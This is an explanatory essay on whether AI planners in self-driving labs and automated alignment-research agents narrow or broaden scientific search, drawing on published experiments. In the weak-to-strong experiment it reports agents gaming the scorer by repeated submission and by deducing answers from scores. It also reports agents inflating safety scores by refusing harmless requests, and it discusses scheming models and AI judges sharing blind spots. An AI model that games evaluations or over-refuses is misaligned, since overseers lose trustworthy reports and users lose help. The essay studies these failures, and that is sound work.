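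In *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (2025), MacKnight, Regio and colleagues compared language models with Bayesian optimization on six sets of reactions. Chemists had already run every combination of ingredients and conditions in each set, so the software could look up the result of any reaction that either method chose. One set had 4,608 reactions, which combined three bases, four ligands (molecules that bind to the catalyst), 16 starting materials and 24 additives.

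The comparison covered 18 language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and six versions of Bayesian optimization. Each planner ran 20 separate 20-step searches on each set. On the five sets with a single goal, the leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimization, and their advantage grew where good reactions were rare. Bayesian optimization did better on the sixth set, which required making one product while avoiding another.

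MacKnight and colleagues measured breadth by the Shannon entropy of each search's choices. They divided the entropy for each ingredient by its highest possible value, which gives a score from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores over all the ingredients. With four ligands and 20 experiments, a search that uses each ligand five times scores 1 for ligands, and a search that uses only one scores 0. A search that uses one ligand 17 times and each of the others once scores 0.42.

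The language models generally had higher entropy than Bayesian optimization on all six sets. Their results were usually at least as good, which suggests they weren't switching between options just because they had failed to find a good one. On mathematical problems, however, Redko and colleagues found that language models stayed close to the best point so far. The models in that study weren't told what they were optimizing, whereas MacKnight and colleagues' models were given the names of the chemicals, which may have helped them pick alternatives worth trying. The two studies also compared the models with different methods and measured breadth differently.

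Most of these reactions are standard ones that chemists have written about for decades, which favours a planner trained on the literature. Memory of the datasets can't explain all of the results, because the models also did well on a recently published dataset that was probably not in their training data. But that dataset covered amide coupling, one of the most familiar reactions in medicinal chemistry. For less studied reactions, MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimization, or giving the language model key papers. Some models also wasted steps by proposing experiments they had already done, despite instructions not to.

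Recorded data also limit what a search can find, because a planner can choose only from the options chemists listed. On one dataset, even random choices reached close to 100% conversion, so the dataset hardly distinguished good planners from bad ones.

Two laboratories could run the same 20 varied reactions and both score close to 1, so high entropy within each search doesn't mean that the searches differ. The score can also overstate the breadth of a single search because it treats each ingredient separately. A search that always paired the first ligand with the first solvent, the second with the second, and so on could score 1 for both ingredients while testing only four of the 16 possible pairs.

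### A robot without a goal

All the planners in that comparison were searching for the best reaction. *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior* (Grizou, Points and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot built to search for variety instead. It mixed four oils in different proportions, placed droplets of each mixture in water and filmed them for 90 seconds. Software then measured the droplets' speed and counted them after some had divided.

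Before each experiment, the software picked a random target, such as fast droplets that hardly divide. It used all the earlier results to estimate which recipe would come closest to that target, and the robot made that recipe. Many of the targets were physically impossible, but trying to reach them still produced droplets that behaved unusually.

Grizou and colleagues compared this method with choosing recipes at random, running each three times with 1,000 experiments per run. At 27°C, the method covered 73% of the range of behaviour that they counted as observable, while random choice covered 22%. The method produced more variety in 128 experiments than random choice did in 1,000. It also found an average of 395 recipes for droplets that moved faster than 3 millimetres a second, compared with 29 with random choice.

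Randomly chosen recipes would have scored well on entropy, yet most of them produced droplets that behaved similarly. A wide range of experiments can therefore produce similar results, and the variety of results matters more to a scientist looking for surprises.

The robot also helped its builders discover an effect of temperature that they weren't looking for. In an early set of three runs, the first two produced droplets faster than 5 millimetres a second, but the third did not. After checking the chemicals, the robot and the software, Grizou and colleagues suspected the room temperature, which they had neither controlled nor recorded. They repeated the experiments at 22.6°C and 27.0°C. The curious robot found 93 fast recipes at the lower temperature and 395 at the higher one. Random choice found 19 and 29, a difference that could be due to chance. A laboratory that used random choice would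 therefore probably have missed the effect.

Temperature wasn't one of the settings the robot could change. People noticed the anomaly because they had run the same search three times and expected the same results. Repeating a search wastes effort when laboratories want to cover more ground, but here it exposed a cause nobody had thought to include.

Grizou and colleagues compared their robot only with random choice, and people had chosen the two kinds of behaviour it explored. Random choice has had successes too. *The rise of automated curiosity-driven discoveries in chemistry* describes how MacMillan and co-workers paired starting materials at random and discovered a reaction with possible uses in drug development.

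### The same opening three times

In their dye-mixing laboratory, Qin and colleagues ran each planner once on each of three targets, which gives a little evidence about what happens when one AI agent starts the same kind of search more than once. The table shows how many mixtures each planner needed to match each target within the instrument's error.

| Target | Bayesian optimization | Language-model agent |
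|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | not reached in 48 | 11 |

The agent was faster than Bayesian optimization every time, but part of its lead came from starting with fewer mixtures. Qin and colleagues set Bayesian optimization to begin with 12 random mixtures, while the agent began with five that it chose itself. The agent finished 11 steps sooner on each of the first two targets, and its smaller starting set could account for seven of those steps.

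In all three campaigns, the agent started with the same five mixtures. The first was the centre of the design space, with equal volumes of the three dye solutions and water. The other four were the corners of that space, each a single liquid. The prompt labelled the settings x and the measurements y and didn't mention colour, so the agent's knowledge of dyes can't explain the choice.

If three laboratories had used this agent, they would have run 15 opening experiments on only five different mixtures. Three laboratories using Bayesian optimization with random starts would have run 36 opening experiments, almost certainly all on different mixtures. The agent's way of starting was more efficient for one laboratory but would have given a group less variety.

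Three campaigns are too few to show how reliably the agent opens this way. An agent that did so only 40% of the time would still do it three times in a row in about 6% of cases. The opening is sensible because it shows what each liquid does alone and what the liquids do together, and a statistician might well choose it. Separate laboratories that opened identically could also use their measurements of the same five mixtures to check whether their instruments agree.

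The opening took up only five of the 48 steps, and the searches then went in different directions. On the first target, the agent concentrated on the yellow dye. On the second, it decided that the red dye was unimportant and studied the other two. On the third, it tried small amounts of red and yellow. The agent was clearly responding to its results, but each campaign had a different target, so nobody knows whether three laboratories with the same target would also have searched in different directions after the opening.

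The two planners reached different solutions for the second target. Their final mixtures were visibly different colours, though they absorbed similar amounts of light at the three wavelengths the instrument measured. A laboratory that used only one planner would have found only one of these solutions. There was only one campaign per planner, so the difference might come from the random start rather than the planning method.

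Both planners narrowed their searches towards the end. In its failed campaign, Bayesian optimization settled on almost uniformly red mixtures. The agent repeated nearly identical mixtures once it concluded that only measurement noise separated it from a perfect match. On the third target, it ran simulations to work out how best to get a closer reading by chance. The agent could have used those steps to test new parts of the design space, but the task rewarded only a closer match.

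### When prior knowledge outweighs results

Laboratories with different results can still get similar advice, and how similar it is depends on how much weight their AI gives to those results. Suppose an agent scores each candidate experiment by giving a weight w to its prior knowledge and 1 − w to what the laboratory has found. If the two vary equally across candidates and have nothing to do with each other, and the findings of two laboratories are also unrelated, the correlation between the laboratories' scores is

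w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

When prior knowledge has a weight of 0.9, the correlation is 0.99, so the two laboratories rank the candidates almost identically. The correlation falls to 0.5 with equal weights and to 0.06 when prior knowledge has a weight of 0.2.

The language models that Gupta and colleagues tested on gene experiments seemed close to the first case, since they found about as many relevant genes when given shuffled results as when given real ones. The models chose 640 genes over five rounds from more than 18,000. Two laboratories choosing that many at random would share about 23 genes, while two working down the same fixed ranking would share all 640.

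However, Gupta and colleagues counted the relevant genes the models chose, not how much the choices overlapped between runs. A model could respond to shuffled results by switching to other genes that were no better or worse, and the count would stay the same. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) goes further than this evidence when it says the selections themselves didn't change. The experiment shows that those models gained nothing from feedback, so they would probably have given different laboratories much the same list.

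Making such a model more effective doesn't necessarily make its advice more varied. Gupta and colleagues had a language model name only five genes in each round, then filled the rest of the batch with the untested genes most similar to those five. With a small Llama model on one dataset, this method found an average of 163 relevant genes, compared with 63 when the model chose whole batches using a gene-similarity tool. But if two laboratories' models named the same five genes in the first round, both would get the same batch.

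Newer models respond to results. Edwards and colleagues found this with gene screens, and the agent in the dye laboratory did so after its opening experiments. The danger of identical advice is therefore greatest in the first round, before there are any results. That round matters most when experiments are so expensive that a laboratory can afford only a few.

### What laboratories already share

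Many self-driving laboratories use similar planning methods. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (Brown, Soni and colleagues, 2026) lists ten well-known laboratories or families of laboratories in materials science. Eight of them used Bayesian optimization or the type of statistical model it usually relies on. According to Chen and colleagues, Bayesian optimization and closely related methods also dominate the search for new formulations of soft materials, such as gels and polymer blends.

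Software spreads in the same way. Brown and colleagues name three systems for running automated laboratories, ChemOS, ARES OS and AlabOS, and note that open-source software lets a new laboratory reuse another's components and patterns of experimental design. This saves work but also spreads the same default settings. Brown and colleagues chose their ten laboratories as examples, so the list can't show how common any package is, and it doesn't cover which language models laboratories use.

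Laboratories can use the same method without running the same experiments. Those on the list worked on carbon nanotubes, adhesives, battery electrolytes and 3D-printed structures, among other things, and experiments in such different fields can't duplicate each other. Overlap is more plausible among the three that worked on solar cells, though even these studied different materials and ways of making them.

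Some funding also goes to shared programmes. Brown and colleagues describe a $200 million Canadian grant to the Acceleration Consortium, a network of universities, companies and government bodies, and a €20 million European project on batteries. Companies have begun to sell experiments on automated equipment through the cloud. If many researchers came to depend on a few such services, they would share instruments and procedures as well as planners. But these services also give access to people who can't afford to build a laboratory, and who may ask questions that researchers in existing laboratories never would.

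No published study appears to have compared the experiments that independent self-driving laboratories choose for the same problem. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that tested how well such laboratories search. Researchers in those studies compared the algorithms that plan the experiments with random choice, evenly spaced experiments, people or other algorithms, and mostly measured how quickly each reached a good result. In the typical comparison, the planning algorithm needed about a sixth as many experiments as the alternative, but ten laboratories could all achieve that while searching the same part of the range of possible experiments.

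A few of the tests in the review give some evidence about variety within one search. In a simulated search for gold and silver nanoparticles, for instance, Jiang and colleagues' planner had found nine of ten classes of optical behaviour by its 27th step and all ten by its 78th. But to measure variety between laboratories, researchers would need to compare several searches on the same problem and count the experiments they had in common. MacKnight and colleagues have published the full record of every search they ran, so researchers could already count the shared experiments for 18 language models without running another reaction.

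### One planner for five laboratories

Laboratories can also share a planner on purpose, so that it divides the work between them. *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023) describes how one cloud-based AI planner directed experiments in five laboratories around the world, in a search for organic molecules that can amplify light in a laser. The laboratories had different equipment and skills, and they didn't have to follow the same schedule.

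According to the University of Toronto, the collaboration, led by Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and Han Hao, found at least 21 top candidates in two months, compared with ten to 20 in the previous few decades. The verified results included a device with the best light emission of its kind.

A shared planner has the information about every laboratory's work that Desautels and colleagues' batch rule needs, so it can avoid the duplication that separate copies of the same planner might cause. But the five laboratories were relying on one plan for one goal. If the planner had wrongly ruled out a family of molecules, none of them would have had a reason to test it, whereas five independent groups might have disagreed about it.

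Finding 21 candidates shows that the search was productive, but not how different the molecules were. The collaboration also didn't run a comparison search in which each laboratory planned for itself, so faster equipment and pooled skills, rather than the planner, might explain much of the improvement over earlier decades.

### New to the laboratory or new to science?

A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a search has found something new. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers gave A-Lab a list of compounds that computer calculations predicted would be stable. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays. According to the corrected version of the paper, A-Lab made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17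 days, after trying 353 recipes.

The targets ranged widely, covering 33 elements and 40 types of crystal structure, but the recipes stayed closer to existing knowledge. For each target, a model trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make it, by analogy with known materials. These suggestions produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and they were more likely to work when the known material closely resembled the target. The robot could therefore repeat habits in the published recipes, like those that Jia and colleagues found among crystal chemists.

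If the first recipes failed, another algorithm used the results to choose new ones. These new recipes produced the other six compounds and raised the yield of three more. The algorithm also narrowed the search, by up to 80% in some cases, by skipping recipes that earlier experiments had shown would form the same intermediate products. This narrowing saves effort without giving up much, as long as the intermediates determine what happens next.

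In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned both the X-ray analysis of A-Lab's compounds and whether the compounds were new. They concluded that two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known materials whose atoms are less regularly arranged than the calculations had assumed.

A prediction system can systematically mistake known materials for new ones. The database behind A-Lab's targets describes every compound as perfectly ordered, with each kind of atom in its own fixed positions, but in many real crystals two metals share the same positions at random. If chemists already know the disordered material but the database lists only an ordered version, the material can appear to be new. Other laboratories that used the same database would make the same mistake.

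Gerbrand Ceder, whose group runs A-Lab, defended the results in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. In January 2026, the team published an *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), which described the materials as "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". The team had reanalysed the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive.

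The reanalysis supports the claim that A-Lab can make its target compounds, but it doesn't resolve the objection about novelty, because the team counts a disordered version of a target as a success. A month after the correction, Brown and colleagues still wrote that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58. Anyone who measured a field's breadth by counting reported discoveries would have included all 41.

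### Experiments that the equipment can't run

The steps available to A-Lab's planner also limited the breadth of its search. Eleven of the 17 compounds A-Lab couldn't make had reactions that were too slow. Longer heating, or grinding the product and heating it again, might have helped, but the planner couldn't choose either. When people ground the samples and heated them to higher temperatures, they made two of the missing compounds.

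Laboratories may also choose their questions to suit their robots. Brown and colleagues advise builders of self-driving laboratories to pick a valuable problem that automated equipment can study in fast cycles, since one slow step removes much of the benefit. This is good advice for a single laboratory, but if most laboratories follow it, a coating that takes five years to corrode will attract less attention than a dye that a robot can measure in minutes, even if the coating matters more. Brown and colleagues suggest using faster measurements that correlate with the slow one, which would make some of these problems practical for automated laboratories to study.

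More adaptable equipment would help too. Brown and colleagues first used their laboratory, Ada, to study materials for solar cells, then rebuilt parts of it to study devices that convert carbon dioxide into other chemicals. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Building Labs* that this kind of manual engineering is now the main obstacle, because AI agents can propose experiments that existing laboratories cannot run. Given a scientific goal, their system designs the laboratory's layout, the robots' skills and the experimental procedure. They tested it by making quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals, in a real laboratory.

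## What do experiments with automated alignment researchers show?

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems behave as people intend, for example by training them not to deceive users. AI companies want to automate it because they have too few people to test all their ideas, and because safety work could otherwise fall behind AI development.

Automated alignment researchers (AARs) are AI agents built to do alignment research. They work entirely in software, so it is easy to record every idea and to compare several teams working on the same problem. Self-driving laboratories still lack this kind of comparison. An Anthropic research programme ran two experiments with Claude agents. Agents that started in different directions did better in one experiment, but different starting points made no difference in the other.

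### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small-scale version of this problem by having a small model teach a larger one. In this experiment, the small model judged which of two chat responses was better and made many mistakes. The copies of Claude had to find a way to train the larger model as well as possible using these unreliable judgements.

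Their score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the larger model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

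The most important comparison for the question of narrowing is between two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point. One was told to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another to change how much weight each piece of training data received. The other team got no directions. Claude sorted every idea into one of eleven families of methods, and Wen and colleagues calculated the Shannon entropy of the families the agents were working on at each moment. This entropy measures how much the agents differed from one another, not how widely each one searched.

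The agents with starting points kept their variety, while those without soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The agents without starting points also progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they still almost tripled the human score, which puts their own score just under 0.7.

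Having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance didn't help. The list also leaned heavily towards self-training, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Agents working from the list did much worse than agents given vague directions, partly because the ideas lacked variety and partly because the agents committed to ideas that early tests would have ruled out.

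The experiment had only one team of each kind, and agents shared their findings on a forum, so one lucky discovery could have raised a whole team's score. The difference between the teams might shrink if someone repeated the experiment. The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random starting values and kept the best. Others changed one answer at a time and used the score to work out which answer was correct. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

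### Ten failures, each with a favourite fix

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AARs well-studied problems. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce one of ten failures in a small model. The failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

Four other Claude agents first wrote a survey of published methods. The team then worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard before proposing a method, then trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program tested the result on three to five benchmarks. A method's score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 40% of one gap and 10% of the other would score 20%. A method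 had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, most of them similar to those already popular in published research. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues call the set of methods for each failure a "method monoculture", though the dominant method differed between failures.

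The percentages overstate how similar the methods were. In one sycophancy run, 74% of the methods also adjusted the model's internal activity, typically to produce cleaner answers for it to learn from, but these are counted as the same kind of method as those that didn't. Convergence is also not unique to AI. On deception, the best idea from a human researcher and the best method from the agents relied on the same basic mechanism, training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure to lie.

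That human idea was one of 30 that Chen and colleagues collected from 28 alignment researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers chose. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues also ran 30 teams that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups scored about the same, so the agents didn't need a person to choose their first idea. But both groups read the same kind of survey, so the experiment didn't test whether they could do without human research.

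In two further runs, a Claude model rejected any proposal it didn't find surprising enough, and the agents had to submit another. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. Some of the increase in the agents' scores was to be expected, because Claude models also gave the novelty scores.

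The benchmark scores were as good as before or better. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model generates difficult situations for the model under test and another judges its behaviour. The novel method for power seeking did much better than the conventional one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse than the conventional one and was barely safer than no training. Novelty can lead to a better method, but in these two runs it did not predict which method would work outside the benchmarks.

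### Why did different starting points help only once?

Chen and colleagues report that the breadth of a search didn't correlate with its success, since variety stayed roughly flat while the best score kept rising. That doesn't establish whether a more varied team would have scored higher. They tested the effect of variety more directly on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Seven teams had no human idea, seven had one human idea shared by all five agents, and seven had a separate human idea for each agent.

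The teams with five ideas started out more varied than the teams that shared one idea. Their entropy was 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally common families of methods out of a possible eight, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families, and their final scores were similar.

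| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues, jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per team | 9 | 5 |
| Shared starting material | code for published methods | survey of published methods |
| Shared forum | yes | yes |
| Different starting points | vague directions | specific human ideas |
| Variety that resulted | lasted | gone after about 20 methods |
| Effect on score | higher | none detected |
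| Teams of each kind | 1 | 7 |

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Wen and colleagues compared variety that lasted with variety that collapsed early, while Chen and colleagues compared short-lived variety with none. Nobody has yet shown what would happen on jailbreaks if five agents each stayed in a different family.

The forum can't fully explain why the agents converged again in the second experiment, because both experiments had one. Chen and colleagues think the published literature led agents to the same methods, and their agents had a survey of it to read. Each agent also began every proposal in a fresh session, with only a file of notes from its earlier work, and reread the survey and the leaderboard. An agent that had started with an unusual idea therefore saw the standard methods and the current winner every time.

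The same shared material seems to have made the search more successful. In tests on sycophancy, a team with the full set-up closed 23.3% of the gap, while a team without the forum closed 17.1%. Of two teams without internet access, the one with the survey closed 29.4% and the one without it closed 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeated runs could differ by more than these teams did. If the effects are real, hiding the survey or the forum to keep agents different would reduce their performance.

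The harm from converging on familiar ideas probably also depended on the problem. Published methods for weak-to-strong supervision had recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so a team that settled on a familiar idea missed a large possible improvement. On sycophancy and power seeking, agents could keep raising their scores by refining a familiar method. Similarly, Zollman's simulated scientists lost nothing by agreeing early if they agreed on the better treatment.

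### Did variety fall during the runs?

Chen and colleagues describe the change in variety over a run in two ways that are hard to square at first. Their main results describe it as roughly flat with a slight decline. An appendix describes most of the ten searches as collapsing onto a single mechanism partway through, while those on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end. (Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than doing the task.)

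Both descriptions can be true because the first is of an average. Suppose variety, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in seven runs and rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in the other three. The average falls only from 0.51 to 0.46, even though variety fell by a third in most runs. The separate runs are a better guide for a laboratory that runs one team on one problem.

The appendix also describes the early, exploratory part of a run as the productive part, because the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. This is weak evidence that exploration caused the gains. On average, variety was almost as high later, when progress was slow. The best score so far also rises fastest at the beginning of almost any search. If 150 methods had random scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best score among the first 37 would average about 98% of the best score among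 all 150.

### What a benchmark catches

Converging on one method does little harm when a benchmark shows that the method is failing. When working on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty, Chen and colleagues' agents mostly used ordinary fine-tuning at first, then switched to preference optimization once it scored better. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

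A benchmark gives feedback only on what it measures. One team tried to stop a model from obeying malicious instructions hidden in the text it was reading, and received scores from only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

A larger experiment shows how much depends on thinking of the right measurement beforehand. Twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model to avoid ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. Chen and colleagues had guessed that refusing more requests would be the easiest way to look safe, so they rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. The highest-scoring version, at 48.0, failed that check, and the best version that passed scored 21.6. Of the 73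 versions that failed any check, 69 refused harmless requests too often. Without the refusal check, the agents would have delivered the version that scored 48.0, which was much less helpful.

Checking methods one at a time can also miss a fault that many of them share. Chen and colleagues tested whether each winning method had damaged the model's general abilities. The model's score for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Every method passed because each drop was within the margin of error. If rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in 1,000 times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, since all ten tests used the same questions and some used the same model, but the pattern is more concerning than any single result.

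The favourite methods may have side effects that their own benchmarks don't cover. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that methods that train a model to answer consistently reduced some failures, such as reward hacking, but strengthened others, especially sycophancy. The best method against deception in Chen and colleagues' experiment belongs to this broad group, and the team that found it received no score for sycophancy. Nobody has shown that this method made sycophancy worse, and Africa and Mani worked with models they had deliberately made to misbehave. But if every team adopted such a method, they would all get the same side effect.

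Sharing a method doesn't necessarily increase the total number of flaws. Suppose a company relies on ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, so that on average one is flawed. If the flaws are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one safeguard is flawed. If all ten use one method and share any flaw in it, there is a 90% chance that none is flawed and a 10% chance that they all are. The shared method is more dangerous when the safeguards are meant to back one another up, but less dangerous when a single failure would be enough to cause a disaster.

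### Ten papers that may count as one

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could lead a company to conclude that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the AI agents is trying to deceive anyone. Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in the real world, or combining many findings into one estimate of the risk.

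They imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose researchers begin with a 50% probability that it is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and the researchers still think there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers reveal nothing. The probability is then

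0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

The risk is about 100 times higher than it looked, although nobody made a mistake in any of the papers.

Human researchers share assumptions too, as nineteenth-century physicists did when they believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", an example Bowkis and colleagues mention. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in AI research because many agents have the same internal settings, training data and training methods. Training an agent to produce work that people approve of also removes only the mistakes that people notice.

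Physicists eventually abandoned the aether because experiments contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on that kind of correction, because the contradicting evidence might be a disaster caused by a released model. They also list steering a body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, as a task that is hard to check. A team may therefore be unable to tell that its research has converged.

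Their argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it applies less strongly to the two Anthropic experiments, where the agents worked towards scores that people had chosen. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research without such scores. It is still unknown how much worse AI agents are than people at spotting shared assumptions, but several studies have tested whether different AI models make the same mistakes.

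### When the reviewer shares the researcher's mistakes

Two accurate models will agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. A measure called error consistency allows for this:

k = (observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

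If the two models match on 91% of questions, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because the more accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama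 model 51%.

Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how similar models' mistakes were. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The study also found that a strong model gained more from a weak teacher when the two made different mistakes, which is relevant to the problem that Wen and colleagues' agents worked on. Goel and colleagues caution that correlations can't prove that similarity caused either effect.

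More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

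For three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this gives 3 / 2.12, or 1.4. Adding two judges from other companies therefore contributed less than half a judge's worth of independent evidence. Judges from different companies were about as similar as judges from the same one. Some of the correlation may come from errors in the answer key, since good judges would all disagree with a wrong answer. But if the judges do share mistakes, checking whether they agree won't reveal them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that shared errors that are internally consistent leave no contradiction to detect.

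Reviewing papers is closer to what an AI supervisor of research would do, and the evidence there is more mixed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. AI reviewers also had 16 recurring weaknesses that people didn't share, such as a limited grasp of a subfield's methods. Yet about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and the scientists rated GPT-5.2's criticisms above those of each paper's best human reviewer. A second AI reviewer therefore added fewer new points to a human panel than the first did.

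Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, so the systems missed partly different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Real papers may contain a different mix of errors, but this pattern is worrying for alignment, where the most serious flaw in a study may be a test that nobody ran.

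Chen and colleagues' experiment relied on one family of models at nearly every stage. Claude models wrote the survey, proposed the methods, checked the code for cheating, invented the Petri scenarios and judged the results. In one trial, the model under study was also a Claude, an early version of Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 trained it on about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

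The results may still be right. In the main experiments, some benchmarks used fixed rules instead of an AI judge, and people inspected examples from every benchmark before the agents began. But if Claude models failed to recognize some kind of bad behaviour, the researcher wouldn't look for it, the auditor wouldn't test for it and the judge wouldn't mark it down. The experiment also left out some known problems, such as political bias, and Anthropic notes that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

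### Can cheap ideas make up for poor judgement?

Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of "taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Agents that can try every idea don't need to be good at guessing which will work. In the weak-to-strong experiment, an hour of an agent's work cost about $22, including computing. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running the language model alone at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Wen and colleagues found that their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and wonder whether good research needs taste "or just diversity".

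Having agents try many ideas can replace judgement only if the ideas are different enough. If each of 300 ideas has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. But if 98% of them belong to one family, as they did on sycophancy, and that family can't solve the problem, only six ideas are left and the chance of success falls to 6%.

Someone also has to recognize the good ideas. Suppose 1,000 ideas include ten that work, and a test passes nine of those ten but also 5% of the rest. About 59 ideas pass, and about 50 of them don't work. With ten times as many ideas, about 590 pass, including about 500 that don't work. Repeating the test removes errors due to chance, but not errors caused by a flaw in the test.

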